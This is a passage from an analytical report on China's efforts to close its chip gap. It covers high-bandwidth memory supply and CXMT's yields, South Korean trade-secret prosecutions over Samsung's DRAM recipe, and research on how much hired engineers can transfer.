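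She also thinks that poaching has slowed over the past three to five years, partly because the US and Taiwan tightened their rules and partly because China now has more chip engineers of its own. The investigation figures can't show whether she is right. The former Blue Ocean designer has become more careful. When another small company approached him, he turned the job down because he could find little information about it. He later joined an American chip design company after checking who owned it.

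## Memory chips and the recruitment of South Korean engineers

SK Hynix earned 50 percent of global high-bandwidth memory (HBM) revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to rounded Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). The October 2022 US rule keeps many of Micron's engineers from working in advanced Chinese memory fabs, so Chinese companies seeking experienced memory engineers look first to South Korea.

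The main recruiter is CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), which was founded in Hefei in 2016 and is China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers. South Korean courts have since convicted former employees of Samsung and SK Hynix of taking technology for use in China, though most of these cases concern ordinary DRAM or other chips rather than HBM.

### Why memory limits an AI chip

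To generate a token, a chip has to read every parameter that the model uses for it. Suppose these parameters take up 100 gigabytes, for example 100 billion parameters at eight bits each. The highest possible speed for one user is then the memory bandwidth divided by 100 gigabytes:

- at 1.6 terabytes per second, as in Huawei's Ascend 950PR: 1,600 ÷ 100 = 16 tokens per second
- at 4 terabytes per second, as in the 950DT: 4,000 ÷ 100 = 40 tokens per second

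A faster computing die would not raise either number.

Serving many users in a batch raises the chip's total output, but each conversation's key-value cache must also fit into memory, and the chip reads it at every step. If each cache takes up 2 gigabytes, the 950PR's 128 gigabytes have room for the parameters and 14 conversations. Reading all of it takes 0.08 seconds, so the chip generates at most 175 tokens per second in total. The 950DT has room for 22 conversations in its 144 gigabytes and can generate about 610 tokens per second, 3.5 times as many.

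*How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) explains that memory has long improved more slowly than processors. HBM narrows the gap mainly by using more connections. A stack of HBM3, the generation that Nvidia's H100 uses, has 1,024 data lines that each carry up to 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of up to 819 gigabytes per second. A standard PC memory module has 64 lines and delivers about 51 gigabytes per second at the same speed per line. Using 1,024 lines is practical only if the memory sits within millimetres of the processor.

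### How HBM is built

1. **Making the memory dies.** A DRAM fab prints billions of cells on a wafer, each with a transistor and a tiny capacitor that stores one bit as an electric charge. HBM3 dies are three or four times as large as those for ordinary memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, so far fewer fit on a wafer.
2. **Connecting top and bottom.** Machines etch thousands of holes into each die and fill them with metal. These through-silicon vias carry signals up and down the finished stack. Zakaria gives their width as 3 to 5 micrometres and their depth as less than 100.
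3. **Thinning.** The manufacturer grinds away the back of the wafer until the metal is exposed. The remaining silicon is a few hundredths of a millimetre thick and bends or cracks easily.
4. **Stacking and bonding.** Machines place eight, twelve or sixteen memory dies on top of one another. Samsung and Micron add a film between the dies and bond each layer with heat and pressure. SK Hynix melts all the joints at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Its method is faster and carries heat away better, but thin dies warp more easily.
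5. **Adding a base die.** The stack sits on a further die that passes signals between the memory and the processor. However good the memory dies are, the base die sets the upper limit on bandwidth.

Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that about 35 percent of CXMT's HBM3 memory dies work. If CXMT stacked eight untested dies, all eight would work only about once in 4,400 attempts. Manufacturers avoid this by testing the dies before stacking them, but thinning and bonding can still ruin good dies, and one bad joint can make the whole stack unusable.

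If each layer succeeds with probability *p*, a stack of *n* layers succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Wang and colleagues estimate that 70 percent of CXMT's eight-layer stacks survive, so each layer succeeds about 95.6 percent of the time. At that rate, 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks and 49 percent of sixteen-layer stacks would survive. CXMT's overall yield for eight layers is 35 percent of 70 percent, or about 25 percent. For twelve layers it would be about 20 percent, even if the memory dies were no harder to make.

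### Foreign memory before and after the ban

Chinese chip designers could buy HBM from South Korea until the end of 2024. On 2 December 2024, the US Commerce Department announced controls on HBM sales to China, including HBM that foreign companies make with American technology. The controls cover stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Every type then in production exceeded that threshold, but there is an exception for some of the slower ones. Wang and colleagues write that, in practice, the three large suppliers may not sell China HBM2E, the generation before HBM3, or anything faster.

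The controls on HBM took effect at the end of December, which gave buyers about a month to stock up. China built up a stock of 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, a summary of *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million in that last month. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs.

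It is unclear how much of this stock belonged to Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* attributes all 13 million stacks to the company, whereas The Decoder attributes them to China as a whole. SemiAnalysis expected the memory to run out by the end of 2025, while CSIS's sources, cited by TrendForce, said Huawei believed it had enough for a year. Notebookcheck reports an expected output of 653,000 910Cs with TSMC dies, which would use only 5.2 million stacks. If the stock ran out in 2025, much of it must have gone into other chips or to other companies.

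Some foreign HBM still reaches China. Wang and colleagues describe two routes, based partly on conversations with people in the industry. A Chinese company can buy the memory through a foreign office or a partner in a third country. Alternatively, an intermediary abroad can mount it in a partly assembled module and legally ship that to China, because the US controls exempt memory packaged with a processor. The buyer then removes the stacks and packages them with a Chinese processor. Notebookcheck reports that some products are loosely soldered for this purpose.

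Reuters' sources say this memory can cost several times the normal price. In September 2026 Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese designers, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs made it harder to increase production. The Chinese government seems to regard HBM as its most urgent need. According to The Decoder, the government pressed for looser limits on HBM in trade talks, but not for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

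### Huawei's own memory

Huawei responded by developing its own memory for the Ascend 950 chips, but it has not said who makes the dies. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, noted on 25 November that Huawei was shipping this memory without a named source and that no Chinese manufacturer yet made HBM in volume.

CXMT is the most likely supplier. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT and Huawei to have a custom, non-standard type of HBM, which would allow more bandwidth than CXMT's standard products. Other Chinese memory makers could also be involved, and Huawei could be using dies it bought abroad before the ban.

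The specifications suggest that the cheaper version of the memory, used in the 950PR, is not very advanced. The 950PR has as much memory as the older 910C but only half the bandwidth. The faster version, used in the 950DT, has 25 percent more bandwidth and 12.5 percent more capacity than the 910C's memory. It therefore improves on the foreign stacks that Huawei used before, but Huawei has to make enough of it.

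### CXMT's progress

CXMT began with technology from Qimonda, a German company that was once Europe's leading DRAM maker and went bankrupt in 2009. Wang and colleagues report that CXMT says it obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents, and that it licensed a large set of the company's patents in 2019. CXMT's memory cell design, which places part of each transistor in a trench below the surface, also comes from Qimonda. Karl-Heinz Kuesters, a former Qimonda vice-president, joined CXMT as a consultant. CXMT also hired engineers with experience at American companies, and dozens of Koreans have reportedly worked there.

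The Hefei government paid about 80 percent of the 18 billion yuan for the project's first phase and kept funding CXMT through nearly a decade of losses. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, when a worldwide shortage drove up memory prices. By the second quarter of 2026 it had 10 percent of global DRAM revenue, the fourth-largest share. It has since listed its shares in Shanghai. Alibaba's cloud business owns almost 4 percent of CXMT and is one of its most important customers.

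Little of CXMT's output is HBM, however. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues estimated its capacity as follows:

| End of year | All DRAM, wafers per month | HBM, wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 |

The number of stacks CXMT can make depends on yield. If a wafer holds 500 HBM dies, it has enough for about 62 eight-layer stacks, of which about 15 would work at an overall yield of 25 percent. Using 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would make about 5.5 million working stacks a year, fewer than Samsung reportedly shipped to China in December 2024 alone. At SK Hynix's reported yield of about 70 percent, the same wafers would produce almost 16 million.

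In January 2026, Tom's Hardware described CXMT's plan to produce HBM3 by the end of the year. By June, CXMT was still struggling to supply eight-layer HBM3 reliably, and Wang and colleagues thought it might skip to the next generation, HBM3E. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was making HBM3E in small quantities.

Reuters reported on 28 October that CXMT had sent samples of HBM3E to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months, with yields of only 20 to 30 percent. One source said the samples performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT's version will probably also cost more than foreign ones. Samsung was already selling HBM4, so CXMT would still be at least one generation behind even if it met its schedule.

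CXMT has a financial reason not to hurry with HBM, because ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits per wafer and currently has higher profit margins. CXMT's prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect CXMT to make much more HBM, because they think the government will push it to.

A second Chinese project instead uses hybrid bonding, which joins the metal contacts of two dies directly, without solder. XMC, a foundry that belongs to the flash-memory maker YMTC, bought equipment to package about 3,000 wafers a month this way. Tom's Hardware reported in January that the project had started about two years earlier. Even at full capacity, its output would be a tenth of CXMT's estimated HBM production at the end of 2026.

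Zakaria expects the next generations of HBM to be harder for CXMT. Chinese toolmakers already sell machines that can etch the vertical connections, and the US doesn't restrict bonding equipment. But the finest DRAM processes need EUV lithography, which CXMT can't buy. HBM4 also works best with a base die made on an advanced logic process. CXMT could use a memory process instead, but this would reduce bandwidth by an estimated 10 percent. Zakaria therefore thinks CXMT can make a weaker version of HBM4 but will struggle with its successor, HBM4E.

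### The South Korean criminal cases

The main cases are at different legal stages. South Korean media usually give only the surnames of defendants.

| Defendant | Former role | Technology | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Samsung department head, then CXMT's first head of development | 18 nm DRAM | six years on appeal; Supreme Court ordered a new hearing, February 2026 |
| Jeon | Samsung investment planner | 18 nm DRAM | seven years, cut to five on appeal, October 2026 |
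| Yang and two others | former Samsung staff, then CXMT's second development team | 18 nm DRAM | charged, October 2025 |
| Park | Samsung process engineer | 18 nm DRAM | wanted by Interpol |
| Choi | Samsung and Hynix executive | 20 nm DRAM | arrested, September 2024 |
| Unnamed | SK Hynix employee in China | image sensors | 18 months, upheld August 2026 |
| Unnamed | SK Hynix employee who joined Huawei | chip production | 18 months at first instance, November 2024 |
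| Unnamed | researcher at a Korean company | wafer polishing | prison term, upheld June 2026 |

### How Samsung's recipe reached CXMT

Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) over five years on the world's first 18 nm DRAM process, which it introduced in 2016. Its engineers wrote a process recipe plan that lists about 600 steps, with the machine and settings for each. *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) summarises how the recipe left the company, drawing on reporting by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo.

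Jeon was among the first to go. He joined Samsung in 1987 from a technical high school and spent 28 years there, estimating the cost of new production lines. He left in 2015 after an interpreter for CXMT's chief technology officer approached him. *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026) reports that soon after Jeon started at CXMT in August 2016, he and another former Samsung employee, probably Kim, presented the plan for an 18 nm line to CXMT's management.

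Jeon said CXMT's first recipe was poor. Investigators found that Park, who had worked on Samsung's 18 nm process, copied process information by hand onto 12 pages of a notebook in September 2016, before leaving Samsung. At a hearing in October 2026, prosecutors said CXMT's recipe had grown from 536 steps to 615 after it hired an engineer who appears to be Park. After that, the order of the steps hardly changed.

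Twelve pages for about 600 steps is 50 steps to a page, which is enough room for the sequence and perhaps the machines, but hardly for every setting. Investigators also have a more direct copy, a presentation with photographs of Samsung's recipe, which they found in 2022 while examining a server in a separate case about chipmaking equipment. Kim was involved in both cases, and his arrest led to charges against ten more people, including Jeon and Yang.

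CXMT took precautions. Its executives referred to Samsung by the code name "Yellow Mountain". Some Korean employees officially joined a fertiliser company that CXMT had set up, or travelled to Hefei through other cities. Jeon admitted in court that staff were told to assume Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby, and to send four heart symbols on WeChat if the authorities arrested them or stopped them at the border.

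In April 2026 the Seoul Central District Court found that Jeon had knowingly used stolen Samsung technology, and sentenced him to seven years in prison. He had denied the charges, but on appeal he apologised to Samsung and said he was "100 percent" sure the recipe was Samsung's. CXMT had ordered 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once in 2018, and Jeon argued that no company would take such a risk without a recipe that was certain to work. On 22 October the Seoul High Court cut his sentence to five years because he had not worked directly on the process and was testifying in related cases. Both sides then had seven days to appeal to the Supreme Court.

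Jeon's testimony has to be read with care, because he gained a shorter sentence by cooperating and told the court that he knew nothing about the 18 nm process itself. His certainty came from the size of the order. The central question in the remaining trials is whether engineers could have rebuilt the recipe from memory. Jeon said at his first trial that they could, but on appeal he said it was impossible. Most of the other defendants say they did not know of any theft and developed the process from their combined experience.

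Kim's case may also still be open. An appeal court sentenced him to six years in prison and fined him 200 million won, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring the secrets, using them and passing them on. In July, *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야* (유, 2026) reported a sentence of six years and four months in the CXMT leak. This may be Kim's new sentence, although in October 이 still reported six years for Jeon's fellow presenter.

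Prosecutors estimate that the leak reduced Samsung's sales by 5 trillion won in 2024 alone. That is more than CXMT's revenue for the year, which Wang and colleagues put at about $3.3 billion, or 4.5 trillion won at the exchange rate then. Samsung could have lost more in sales than CXMT took in if CXMT's extra supply pushed down prices, but the estimate is best treated as the prosecution's argument. The evidence of copying also doesn't contradict the account of CXMT's German origins, because a company can take the design of its memory cell from one source and the manufacturing steps from another.

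CXMT began mass production at 18 nm in 2023, seven years after Park filled his notebook. It plans to make HBM with a later process, so the Samsung recipe would have contributed only indirectly to its HBM.

### The Chengdu venture and SK Hynix

In September 2024 South Korean police arrested Choi, a former senior executive at Samsung and Hynix, along with a former Samsung researcher. Choi had founded a memory company, Chengdu Gaozhen, with money from the city of Chengdu. Police alleged that he had hired Korean engineers and used Samsung's 20 nm DRAM technology to build a fab, which made its first test wafers in 2022. Police valued the technology at 4.3 trillion won. Prosecutors had charged him in 2023 over an alleged plan to copy a Samsung plant in Xi'an, China, which he denied.

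The two SK Hynix cases are smaller but involve Huawei. In November 2024 a court sentenced a Chinese woman to 18 months in prison. She had printed about 3,000 pages of documents at SK Hynix in 2022, shortly before she left to join Huawei.

The other defendant worked at SK Hynix's office in China. According to Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information to Chinese firm* (2026), he downloaded documents from the company's server and printed or photographed them. Wang (2026) reports in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* that he leaked secrets to Chinese companies while looking for a new job at firms including Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon. The Seoul High Court upheld his 18-month sentence in August 2026.

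His documents covered both image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in phone cameras and laptops, and hybrid bonding, the method XMC wants to use for HBM. 서울신문's *중국이 무섭게 추격하는데…SK하이닉스 비밀 빼낸 전 직원의 형량* (2026) notes that the court considered whether hybrid bonding was legally an "advanced technology" and held that this depended on the standards at the time of the leak. Of these convictions, this one comes closest to involving HBM, but it doesn't show that HiSilicon received or used anything.

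### What South Korean law protects

South Korea's main law on the subject, the Industrial Technology Protection Act, lets the industry minister designate national core technologies, whose loss abroad could seriously harm the country's security or economy. The list includes design and manufacturing technology for DRAM of 30 nm or finer, so it covers the processes in both the CXMT and Chengdu cases. Companies need government approval to export core technologies they developed with public money, and must report exports of other core technologies in advance.

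Anyone who leaks a core technology abroad faces at least three years in prison. The government raised the other penalties on 22 July 2025:

| | Before | Since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, core technology | 1.5 billion won | 6.5 billion won (about $4.5 million) |
| Maximum fine, other industrial technology | 1.5 billion won | 3 billion won |
| Maximum damages in a civil case | three times the loss | five times the loss |

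The amendment also made cases easier to prove. Prosecutors no longer have to show that a defendant intended the technology for use abroad, only that the defendant knew it would go there. Courts can't apply the heavier penalties to earlier acts, such as the copying of Samsung's recipe in 2016.

Until 13 September 2026, South Korea's criminal code covered spying only for an enemy state, in practice North Korea. A new espionage offence now also punishes passing state secrets to other countries, with at least three years in prison. 박 (2026), in *[기자수첩] 1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로…산업스파이는 ‘간첩’일까*, doubts that the new offence would apply to a case like CXMT's. A core technology is not automatically a state secret, and the law mentions foreign states and similar bodies but not foreign companies. State investors own over 30 percent of CXMT, but prosecutors would still have to show that the defendant acted on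 instructions from a foreign state or in contact with one. A bill that lawmaker Ko Dong-jin introduced in August would add core technologies and foreign companies and raise the minimum sentence to ten years.

Changing jobs is legal if the engineer takes only general skills. Samsung and SK Hynix use non-compete agreements to delay such moves, often for two years. Unlike Taiwan, South Korea has no fixed legal limit on how long these agreements can last. Courts instead consider what the employer needs to protect, the engineer's position, how long and how widely the ban applies, and whether the employer paid for it.

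Such an agreement can be enforced too late to help much. In March 2024, SK Hynix obtained an injunction against an HBM designer who had left for Micron in 2022, but less than five months of the two-year ban remained. Under a 2022 law, employers may also sign agreements restricting moves to foreign competitors with people whom the government designates as specialists in strategic technologies.

### Why engineers go

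Pay is the most obvious reason. 채 reports that CXMT offered Samsung engineers at least twice their salary after tax and guaranteed some of them as much as 3 billion won (about $2 million). Prosecutors say that Yang and the other two members of the second development team each received 1.5 to 3 billion won over four to six years, or three to five times what Samsung paid.

A blocked career can also be a motive. A researcher at a Korean company gave a Chinese company technology for polishing wafers after his employer passed him over for promotion, according to 이데일리's *승진 탈락하자…반도체 기술·인력 중국에 넘긴 연구원, 2심도 실형* (2026). According to the article's headline, he also supplied the Chinese company with staff. The Daejeon High Court upheld his prison sentence in June 2026 and, according to 서울신문, increased his accomplices' sentences.

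Foreign offers are more attractive to older engineers. Large South Korean companies often push managers out in their fifties, before the legal retirement age of 60, and can decline to renew executives' contracts each year. An engineer in that position may have a decade of work left but few South Korean employers to choose from, since only Samsung and SK Hynix make advanced memory there. Jeon was probably in his late forties when he left Samsung. His motives are not fully known, but the court that first convicted him questioned whether Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets, and counted this in his favour.

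Harsher sentences may deter people from copying documents, but they do little about these reasons for leaving. According to a survey that 유 cites, 90 percent of South Koreans want tougher punishment, but it may affect recruitment less than they hope.

### Differences from Taiwan

The largest South Korean cases concern memory, while Taiwan's best-known recruits worked on logic chips. But Taiwanese prosecutors have charged a former engineer at the memory maker Nanya, and the South Korean cases also involve SK Hynix's image sensors, which are not memory.

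The authorities also tend to pursue different offences. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau raids companies that it suspects of running unapproved offices, and most of the convictions on record are for running one. South Korean prosecutors accuse individuals of taking or using particular technologies, so a conviction provides more evidence of what left the country.

The difference is partly due to the type of work. Chip designers can work for a Beijing company from Hsinchu, but CXMT's recruits had to develop a manufacturing process, so they moved to Hefei, where the machines were. Of Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, only Huawei appears in these South Korean cases, once as a new employer and once as a company the defendant hoped to join.

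## What hired engineers bring and what they cannot replace

A process recipe, such as the Samsung one that reached CXMT, doesn't cover what to do when the finished chips fail. Experienced engineers know what to do, and Chinese companies hire them assuming they can close a technology gap. Research on earlier moves between chip companies suggests that recruits can save a company a lot of time if it already has machines, money and capable staff. There is much less evidence that they can make up for a lack of these.

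### Know-how on the production line

If dies near the edge of every wafer suddenly stop working, the cause could be an uneven coating, a worn part in an etching machine or too much pressure during polishing. An engineer who has seen the same ring of failed dies before may go straight to the polishing machine, perhaps without being able to say why. A less experienced engineer checks the machines one by one while the plant keeps producing scrap. Asia Business Daily's *Repeated Semiconductor Technology Leaks... Growing Concerns Over Following Japan's Footsteps* notes that even the way engineers arrange and run the equipment directly affects the share of good chips.

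Knowing which experiments to skip can save even more time. A process with 600 steps has almost 180,000 pairs of steps that might affect each other. No plant can test them all, but someone who has brought a similar process into production knows that most of them don't matter.

Even a well-chosen experiment can mislead, because yields vary from wafer to wafer for unrelated reasons. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, estimated this variation from the yields of five chip plants and simulated identical experiments at each. At all but one plant, engineers had a more than 20 percent chance of overlooking a 3 percent improvement. The number of wafers they need, both with and without the change they are testing, is roughly:

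*n* = 12.4 × (*s*/*d*)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of yield between wafers and *d* is the improvement, both in percentage points. The formula allows a 20 percent chance of missing a real improvement and a 5 percent chance of seeing one that isn't there. If *s* is 10 points and *d* is 3, engineers need about 140 wafers of each kind. If *s* is 5, they need about 35. A manager who knows how to keep a production line steady therefore reduces the number of wafers needed for every later experiment.

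The same skill matters when a plant increases production. Managers must decide when to stop changing the recipe and how many machines to add at once, and make sure that supposedly identical machines give the same results.

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that rising yields came from deliberate work to improve them, whereas most earlier research had treated them as a by-product of making more chips. That finding is a good reason to hire engineers with experience in improving yields. But they also found that a company loses some of its knowledge when it moves a new process from one plant to another, because part of what its engineers learned applies only at the original plant. A recruit who moves to another company, with different machines and suppliers, probably loses more. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (2001), in *Managing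 the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, add that a new process depends on complex routines that a company has to replicate internally. Because many people share each routine, a single recruit knows only part of it.

### How much one recruit can change

If each of 600 steps ruins 0.1 percent of the dies, about 55 percent survive. An engineer who perfected 30 of those steps would raise the yield to only 57 percent. The benefit is much larger when one step ruins far more dies than the others. If a single step ruined 30 percent of the dies and the others 0.1 percent each, fixing it would raise the yield from 38 to 55 percent. A recruit is therefore most valuable to a plant with one specific problem that the recruit has solved before.

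Chinese companies have had a similar experience. Min-gyeong Jeon's doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, *The relationship between technological learning by hiring and innovation* (2021), draws on interviews with 29 people in China's chip industry, mostly from 2018 and early 2019. Companies had hired engineers for technologies that were new to the company, such as the metal gates in 28 nm transistors. A Taiwanese yield specialist estimated that someone with the right experience could manage such a task in about half a year.

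A hired manager told Jeon that "a person like me can solve one part of the problem". Hiring a whole team would work better, but it attracts too much attention, so companies usually hire one or two people and give them local staff. The recruits then have to train their teams before they can start. Some complained that local engineers ignored specifications and standard procedures. Others found unfamiliar equipment awkward to use. Nine out of ten hired engineers said they spent time on chores outside their field, such as recruitment and workplace safety.

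Recruits also have a reason not to teach everything they know. One said he would have no value to the company once he had passed on his know-how, so he taught his colleagues only part of it. Another's knowledge was becoming less useful to the company, because his colleagues had largely mastered production on 8-inch wafers and it was hiring new experts from elsewhere for 12-inch wafers. These accounts come from people with an interest in seeming indispensable, but one local engineer agreed that he had learned little from the recruits.

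Experience in Taiwan is also becoming less relevant to SMIC. TSMC began using EUV lithography in volume production in 2019, and its 5 nm process depends on it. An engineer who joined TSMC after that may never have printed the finest layers in several passes with DUV machines, as SMIC does. No foreign foundry has mass-produced a 5 nm-class process without EUV, so SMIC can't hire anyone who has done it.

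### Tracing knowledge through patents

Researchers have used patent citations to estimate how much knowledge moves with an engineer, which interviews can't measure. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied engineers who moved from American companies to companies in other countries. Their knowledge was more likely to move with them if the new employer depended less on its own past technology, if their expertise was far from what it already had, and if they worked outside its core areas. This suggests that recruitment is better for starting something new than for improving what a company already does well. If so, CXMT, which had never made DRAM, probably gained more from its first recruits than SMIC would gain from hiring more now.

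The same researchers looked more closely at South Korea and Taiwan in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (2003):

1. They compared the names on South Korean and Taiwanese chip patents from 1975 to 1995 with those on American ones. This produced 78 probable matches, of which 28 remained after they removed doubtful cases.
2. These 28 engineers had filed 82 patents after moving, with 572 citations of earlier patents.
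3. For each cited patent, the researchers found a control, a patent from the same technology class and about the same date that the engineer had not cited.
4. They counted how many of the cited patents and how many of the controls belonged to the engineer's former employer.

The former employer owned 8.39 percent of the cited patents (about 48) and 3.49 percent of the control patents (about 20), a statistically significant difference (*t* = 3.52). The engineers also cited patents from their former region slightly more often than expected, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

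The result is plausible, but it rests on about 28 additional citations, and a few prolific engineers could account for many of them. The paper also doesn't mention excluding citations of the engineers' own earlier patents, so some of the effect may be engineers continuing their previous work, although that would satisfy a company that hired them to do so.

*The effect of employing knowledge workers from technologically advanced countries* (Fujiwara, 2017) used patents to trace engineers who left Japanese companies for Huawei, Samsung, LG, Hyundai and the Taiwanese manufacturer Hon Hai. All five preferred people with experience in several technical fields. Huawei tended not to hire "star inventors", meaning those who had worked with the most co-inventors. Companies with more Japanese inventors filed more patents, and the link was stronger from 2001 on, which Fujiwara attributes to the companies'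 greater ability to absorb outside knowledge. But an expanding company may hire more foreigners and file more patents because it is growing. The study also covers all kinds of electrical technology, so it doesn't show that Huawei's chip designers learned from Japanese recruits.

Patent records leave out much of what matters in a fab. Companies generally keep temperatures, gas flows and maintenance routines secret, and a production engineer may never file a patent. A Japanese government institute counted 490 engineers who left Japanese electrical manufacturers for South Korean companies between 1976 and 2015, and 196 who left for Chinese ones, but the count includes only those who filed patents (Tech Wire Asia, 2017). Matching people by name is also unreliable, especially for common Chinese and Korean names.

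Patent numbers can also rise without local engineers learning much. *Growing Flow of Technology Drain*, a paper from the Japanese research institute RIETI, describes Japanese engineers who joined the battery maker Samsung SDI. Those of average skill filed about one more patent application a year than before, probably because their new employer set strict quotas. They often worked with other Japanese engineers, so their Korean colleagues may have learned little.

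### What else South Korea and Taiwan had

Samsung is the best precedent for catching up through recruitment. When it began to make DRAM in 1983, it opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and hired Korean engineers from companies such as IBM and Intel. South Korean companies sometimes paid such engineers three or four times what they paid their chief executives. According to Song and colleagues, the laboratory mastered the design and production process of a 64-kilobit memory chip within six months, although foreign competitors had predicted that Samsung could not make one within three years. By 1989, 14 of Samsung's 36 development team leaders had worked abroad, and another 14 had American graduate degrees but had not worked in the United States.

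But Samsung did not have to rely on recruits alone. It licensed its first DRAM designs from Micron, and South Korean chip companies signed 101 licensing agreements between 1983 and 1988. Samsung was also the first DRAM maker to adopt 6-inch and later 8-inch wafer equipment. The toolmakers wanted to prove that their new machines worked, so they gave Samsung full technical support. In 1987 Samsung spent 12.6 percent of its sales on research and development.

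Taiwan combined the same ingredients differently. A government institute licensed foreign technology, mastered it and passed it on to new companies, including TSMC. By 1998, more than 3,000 engineers who had returned from abroad worked in Hsinchu's science park. Returnees from the United States had founded 109 of the park's 222 Taiwanese companies.

Kang, Sato and Ueki (2017) note in *Mobility of Highly Skilled Retirees from Japan* that South Korean and Taiwanese companies also sought out Japanese engineers who had retired or were about to. But *A study on the Role of Japanese Engineers in Korean Industrial Innovation* describes South Korean companies where what some staff had learned in Japan never reached their colleagues, because people changed jobs often and left no manuals.

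Chinese companies can copy the high salaries and research spending, but they can't license TSMC's or Samsung's latest processes. US rules also limit the help they can get from American toolmakers.

### The argument over SMIC and CXMT

The speed of SMIC's progress is the main evidence that recruitment works. Liang Mong-song wrote that his team had gone from 28 nm to 7 nm in three years, a step that took TSMC about seven. The comparison overstates SMIC's progress, because Liang's 7 nm process was only ready for trial production, and a follower can buy machines that toolmakers have already improved on other companies' production lines. But SMIC could also buy such machines before Liang arrived, and it was still struggling with 28 nm.

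The change in CXMT's recipe after it hired a Samsung process engineer is more direct evidence. But investigators say he also copied information, so the case doesn't show what recruits can achieve with experience alone. Documents and experience may be hard to separate anyway, because *Nest without birds* (Wang and Zheng, 2022) found that tacit and written knowledge depend on each other in company inventions.

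HSMC, which ran out of money despite its many recruits from TSMC, is the clearest counterexample. SMIC has money, but some of what it lacks can't be hired:

- **Machines.** A recruit who knows how to run an EUV process can't use that knowledge without an EUV machine.
- **Recipes that fit the machines.** The right settings for an American etching machine may be wrong for a Chinese one. As SMIC replaces foreign equipment, some of its recruits' experience loses its value.
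- **Parts and suppliers.** Yu (2026), in *The manpower problem behind Taiwan's semiconductor resilience*, argues that competitors find Taiwan's dense network of specialised companies hard to replicate. An engineer at TSMC can call in a supplier from nearby, but may not find an equivalent in Shanghai.
- **Wafers to learn from.** Foundries usually develop new processes on machines that also serve customers, so experiments compete with orders. SMIC's production lines are nearly full.

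The Chinese government seems to recognise that it needs the whole supply chain. Its plan for electronics manufacturing from 2026 to 2030 prioritises "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits", according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026).

In 2024 ITIF quoted Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, who said Chinese companies were two generations behind the leaders, just as they had been five and ten years before. If he was right, recruitment had not closed the gap, but Chinese companies had advanced as fast as the leaders.

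The two sides are easier to reconcile if recruitment matters most when a company lacks knowledge rather than equipment. In 2017 SMIC could buy most of the machines it needed but could not use them well, so the right person could make a large difference. It now has a working 7 nm process but no access to EUV machines, so another hire like Liang would probably achieve less.

Chinese companies also develop processes that others want. The flash-memory maker YMTC was the first in its industry to mass-produce chips by bonding wafers together. According to *Complacency in Korea is leading to a brain drain to China*, Chinese media reported that Samsung was using bonding technology that YMTC had patented.

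### Who designs the chips

There is little evidence that the design teams at Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance depend on engineers from Taiwan or South Korea. None of the three publishes where its chip designers trained or previously worked. Jeon's list of interviewees is one of the few indications of where engineers across the industry come from. Eight of her 14 interviewees at Chinese manufacturers were Taiwanese or South Korean, compared with two of 12 at design companies, where the other ten were from mainland China.

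These numbers don't represent the workforce as a whole, because Jeon found people through personal contacts and by searching LinkedIn for those who had worked at leading foreign companies. She also kept the companies anonymous, so it is unclear whether HiSilicon was among them. Still, one would expect this contrast, because a designer can learn from published research, simulations and earlier chips, whereas a process engineer needs access to an advanced fab, and until recently China had none.

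China also had a large design industry of its own to recruit from. It grew from 582 chip design companies in 2010 to 3,243 in 2022, according to ITIF. ITIF also considered Chinese design stronger than Chinese manufacturing. It estimated that SMIC was about five years behind the leaders, but that the design and features of Huawei's 2023 flagship phone were only 18 to 24 months behind.

Most designers at the three companies are therefore probably Chinese engineers who trained in China or returned from abroad, including from American chip companies, though the proportions are unknown. Going abroad may be becoming less common, since only a minority of Tsinghua University's students now do so, according to an AI-generated summary of an essay by the Tsinghua professor Wei Shaojun in Caixin's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025).

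### China's own supply of engineers

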